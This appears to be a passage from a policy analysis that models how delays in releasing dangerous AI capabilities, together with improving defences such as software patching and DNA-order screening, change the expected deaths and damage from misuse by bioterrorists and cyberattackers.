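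Marginal risk can also mislead when several developers use the argument at once. Suppose each of three developers could publish an equivalent model, at a rate of 0.5 a year, and theft adds another 0.2 a year. An adversary then waits about seven months on average to get a model. If one developer holds back, the average wait rises to ten months, so each can truthfully say that its own restraint adds only three months. If all three hold back, the average wait is five years.

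## How speed and extent change the timing and size of harm

If every developer of a dangerous model withholds it, attackers may have to wait years for an equivalent instead of months. Whether the longer wait prevents harm or just moves it to a later date depends mostly on how much defences improve in the meantime. A simple sum makes this explicit:

$$\text{cumulative extra harm} = \sum_{\text{actor classes}} \text{annual harm with access} \times \text{years with access} \times \text{remaining vulnerability}$$

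Remaining vulnerability is 1 on the day a developer first has the capability. A value of 0.5 means that the same attackers with the same AI would do half as much harm as on that day.

The calculations below are illustrations, not published forecasts. They start from the 12,000 extra expected deaths a year in Righetti's model of lone attackers and cover the three years after a capability first appears. That figure applies when every would-be attacker has unrestricted access. It is probably too low, but a higher figure would raise all the death tolls without changing the ratios between them.

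### Delay with and without better defences

Suppose all attackers get the capability on the same day, after a lag of 4, 12 or 24 months.

| Lag | Deaths in three years, constant vulnerability | Deaths in three years, vulnerability halves every year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months | 32,000 | 11,600 |
| 12 months | 24,000 | 6,500 |
| 24 months | 12,000 | 2,200 |

In the middle column, a lag of 4 months leaves 32 months of access at 1,000 deaths a month. In the last column, vulnerability after $t$ years is $2^{-t}$, so a lag of $L$ years gives

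$$12{,}000\int_L^3 2^{-t}\,dt = \frac{12{,}000}{\ln 2}\left(2^{-L}-2^{-3}\right)$$

If vulnerability stays constant, delay alone mostly postpones the harm. Each month of delay prevents 1,000 deaths, but attackers still cause 12,000 a year once they get access. Extending the lag from 4 to 24 months cuts the three-year total by 62% but the ten-year total by only 17%, from 116,000 to 96,000. In the first three years after attackers get access, 36,000 people die regardless of the lag.

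If vulnerability halves every year, the same extension cuts the three-year total by 81% and the ten-year total by 69%. Delay therefore prevents a much larger share of the harm when defences improve. It can still prevent fewer deaths, because better defences already prevent many of the deaths that delay would have. Over three years, delay prevents 9,400 deaths with improving defences and 20,000 with constant ones.

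For a longer lag to reduce total deaths, defences also have to improve during it. If nobody pays for better defences until attackers have the capability, and vulnerability halves every year from then on, the long-run total is about 17,300 deaths whatever the lag. If the halving starts when the capability first appears, the total is 13,700 with a 4-month lag and 4,300 with a 24-month lag.

The sum runs over classes of attacker because they may get access at different times. In Righetti's central values, biology PhDs account for about 1,500 of the 12,000 extra deaths a year, science graduates for 8,000 and people without a science degree for 2,500. If these classes get access after 4, 12 and 24 months respectively and vulnerability is constant, the three-year total is 22,500 deaths. Access eight months earlier would add 5,300 deaths for science graduates and 1,700 for people without a science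 degree.

### When the frontier keeps moving

In the sum above, the capability is fixed, so the lag stops affecting the annual harm once attackers have it. But closed models keep improving, and attackers who rely on open models are always some months behind.

Suppose the annual harm that the newest models would enable doubles every year, starting from $h_0$, and attackers use models that are $L$ years behind. The annual harm at time $t$ is then

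$$h_0\,2^{\,t-L}$$

Cutting the lag from 12 months to 4 moves the whole harm curve eight months earlier. If harm doubles every 12 months, this multiplies the harm at any given date by $2^{8/12}$, or about 1.6. If harm doubled every four months, the multiplier would be $2^{8/4}$, or 4.

Defences can improve in two ways. General measures, such as better backups, may halve vulnerability to every kind of attack each year. This would exactly cancel the doubling, so annual harm would stay constant, though still 1.6 times as high with the shorter lag. Other measures are possible only after a capability has appeared in a frontier model. If these halve vulnerability to each capability every year from its first appearance, annual harm is $h_0\,2^{\,t-2L}$, and cutting the lag to 4 months multiplies it by 2.5. The increase is larger in this case because the shorter lag gives attackers better models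 and also gives defenders less time to prepare for them.

The harm can't double forever. If all 220 million people in Righetti's model could do the laboratory work, his central values would give about 0.28 epidemics a year. That is 24 times the rate in his scenario with AI, or fewer than five doublings. Beyond that point, better laboratory help adds nothing, because the limit is the number of people who want to attack and can get past the other obstacles. With a shorter lag, the rate would reach this limit sooner, but the limit would stay the same.

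### More attackers raise the harm even when an attack is already likely

The extent of diffusion affects how many attacks to expect. If successful attacks are independent and $\lambda$ of them happen in an average year, the chance of at least one in a given year is $1-e^{-\lambda}$. The table uses the worm model's average damage of $39 billion per attack.

| Expected attacks per year | Chance of at least one | Expected damage per year |
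| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 1% | $0.39 billion |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | $3.9 billion |
| 1 | 63% | $39 billion |
| 10 | 99.995% | $390 billion |

At low rates, ten times as many attackers means almost ten times the chance of an attack. Between the last two rows, the chance of an attack rises by just over half, but the expected damage still rises tenfold. A forecast of whether any attack will happen is therefore a reasonable measure of extent for engineered epidemics, which have estimated rates of around 1% a year, but a poor one for common cybercrime.

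The formula assumes that attackers succeed or fail independently, which is often false. WannaCry and NotPetya depended on the same leak. In Righetti's model, lone attackers all depend on a suitable virus already being known, which he gives a 40% chance. If one is known, his other two factors give each attacker a 40% chance of causing an epidemic, or 16% overall. If ten attackers a year got that far and their chances were independent, there would be an 83% chance of at least one epidemic. Because they all depend on whether such a virus is known, the chance under his assumptions is 40%. The expected number of epidemics is 1.6 in both cases. Shared causes thus make a year without any epidemic more likely, but they also make it more likely that several happen together, when hospitals and vaccine makers are already overstretched.

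Copying between attackers raises expected harm without changing the chance of at least one attack, because copying can only begin after a first attack. Suppose each attack inspires an average of 0.5 further attacks, which can inspire others in turn. One original attack then leads to $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = 2$ attacks, so expected harm doubles. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* cites a 2023 finding by UK authorities that criminals often work out how to exploit a flaw from the patch that repairs it, and that in most cases the exploit is widely available on criminal forums within a week. Where tools already spread like this, one capable attacker can equip many others, so giving all of them a better AI model may add less harm than a calculation that assumes independent attackers implies.

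Attempts are also linked when they face the same defence. A repair to a widely used software library, for example, protects everyone who installs it, whoever the attacker is. Suppose there are ten attempts and defences stop 90% of attempts on average. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. If the defence either stops all ten or fails against all ten, that chance is only 10%, but a failure lets in every attacker. The average success rate is 10% in both cases, so we can't use it to tell which one we are in.

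### How quickly organisations fix software

The forecast assumes that vulnerability halves every year, but recent data on patching suggest it is rising. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports findings from the 2026 edition of an annual data breach study by Verizon, a US telecoms company. The median time to fully patch a flaw was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier. More than 13,000 organisations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of those that attackers have used, down from 38%. If vulnerability is proportional to how long flaws stay open, it rose by a third in a year.

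*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes four years of data that the security company Qualys supplied to Verizon, counting each flaw on each machine separately. In 2025, 35% of these cases were still open four weeks after the flaw joined the list, up from 27% in 2024. Abbasi's totals imply about 45% in the first year, so the share had improved before it got worse. Over the same period, the number of cases still open after four weeks rose from 31 million to 184 million, though some of this growth may come from Qualys scanning more machines. Abbasi thinks patching by human teams has reached its limit, a conclusion that favors Qualys because it sells automated tools.

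Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that AI has cut the time attackers need to exploit known flaws from months to hours. Suppose organisations take 43 days to patch a flaw. If attackers need 30 days to build an exploit, the organisations are exposed for 13 days. If attackers need only one day, the exposure more than triples, to 42 days. *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (2026) cites research finding that AI can increase the number of breaches even when attackers and defenders adopt it equally, and longer exposure may be why.

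Verizon's data predate the frontier models of 2026. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme, is a more recent test of how much defenders can do with a head start. Anthropic estimated in its 22 May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that it had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75 of them. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Adding Verizon's 43 days for installation gives about two months, which would fit within a four-month lag.

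Findings spend longer waiting in the queue than being worked on. People have to confirm each one before a maintainer sees it, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the company's public ledger after nearly five months. Of 26,153 findings, it listed 202 as fixed and another 2,096 as reported to maintainers but not yet confirmed as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes, and Garrity couldn't reconcile the two counts. At the pace those counts imply, maintainers would need another two to four years to deal with the flaws already reported to them. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained in June that Anthropic published too little detail for outsiders to judge its claims.

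Owners who repair their own code are much quicker. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic says business customers used a less capable model to patch more than 2,100 flaws within three weeks. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) describes how backlogs grow and the quality of triage falls when people find flaws faster than they can repair them. If an organisation receives reports of 100 flaws a month and repairs 80, its backlog grows by 20 a month. If AI doubles both numbers, the backlog grows by 40 a month.

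Public data are too sparse to show how quickly overall vulnerability is changing. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) examined 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation and found evidence of a patch for only 15.7% of them. Many of the others probably have patches that are missing from open, machine-readable records. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) recommends that organisations begin by measuring how long they take to install a critical patch on every affected machine.

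### Screening of DNA orders and preparation for epidemics

Defences against engineered epidemics, such as the screening of customers and orders by companies that sell synthetic DNA, take years to change. On 5 November 2026, the White House required researchers with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the policy came 15 months after the deadline in the president's order and takes full effect in October 2027. October 2027 is 30 months after OpenAI's o3 matched the top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test.

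Privately funded laboratories and individuals can still buy from suppliers that don't screen. This gap is serious because an attacker needs only one such supplier. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes the 2030 targets set by the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio. Over 80% of companies should screen by then, and 90% of suppliers should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Even if the industry reaches the first target, up to a fifth of companies won't screen. Another target is therefore to keep attackers from finding out which suppliers might let an order through.

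Biosecurity experts welcomed the US policy but had doubts about its funding and coverage, according to reactions from the journal *Science* relayed in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but wasn't sure the responsible agency would get the money to carry it out. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the rules cover new laboratory machines for making DNA but not the many already in use. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects that foreign suppliers may also adopt the US requirements to keep access to the US market.

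Gronvall also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would reduce deaths from natural epidemics as well. Nobody seems to have measured how fast such preparations are reducing the risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls current efforts to make society more resilient to AI "uneven and largely untested". *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes a way to measure a society's ability to cope with shocks from advanced AI. Repeated measurements could eventually replace the assumed rate of halving.

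### Using the lag to adapt

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". She thinks governments can watch the few companies at the frontier, but containing a fixed capability indefinitely would mean watching more and more people, with less and less success, as the capability gets cheaper. She would accept modest delays and use the time to build defences. AISI also describes the lag it measured, 4 to 7 months, as time for defenders to prepare.

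*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* sorts possible measures by where they act. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or less attractive, defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage afterward. In a risk model, these correspond roughly to the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per success. Because these three factors multiply, halving vulnerability in a year requires cutting each by only about 21%. Cuts of that size would still be hard to repeat every year, and the largest gains probably come first.

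Toner also suggests forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier, so that defenders can start before a capability appears. If vulnerability begins to halve six months before the first appearance, the three-year death toll with a 4-month lag falls from 11,600 to 8,200. Better forecasts can provide some of the benefit of delay without restricting anyone's access.

One objection is that the lag is too short. Four months may be enough to patch a browser, but it isn't enough to pass a law on DNA screening or replace old equipment in a power grid. Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short or the adaptations too hard. She adds that new techniques could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no lag for that capability.

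Defences may also not improve without attacks to prompt them. Companies and governments often delay spending on a threat they haven't yet seen, and a longer lag lets them delay for longer. If so, the calculation that applies is the one in which the long-run total is 17,300 deaths whatever the lag. Project Glasswing is some evidence against this, since about 50 organisations began fixing flaws before any comparable open model existed. But they had been shown what the model could do to their own software, which is more persuasive than a forecast about epidemics.

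The hardest capabilities to defend against are those whose harm no patch can remove. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers in a day, but people remain susceptible to a new virus until someone develops, tests and distributes a vaccine. Suppose defences can never prevent 6,000 of the 12,000 deaths a year, while the other 6,000 fall by half every year. The three-year totals for lags of 4, 12 and 24 months are then 21,800, 15,200 and 7,100 deaths. After five years, the deaths that defences can't prevent make up 97% of the annual total, so further work on the rest can reduce that total by at most about 3%.

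For such capabilities, the case for restricting access for as long as possible is much stronger, and Pilz, Heim and Brown advise governments to prepare ways of doing so before the capability spreads. This could take a very large effort. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that nuclear nonproliferation has taken an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable because nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, whereas a downloaded AI model needs only computers, which have many other uses.
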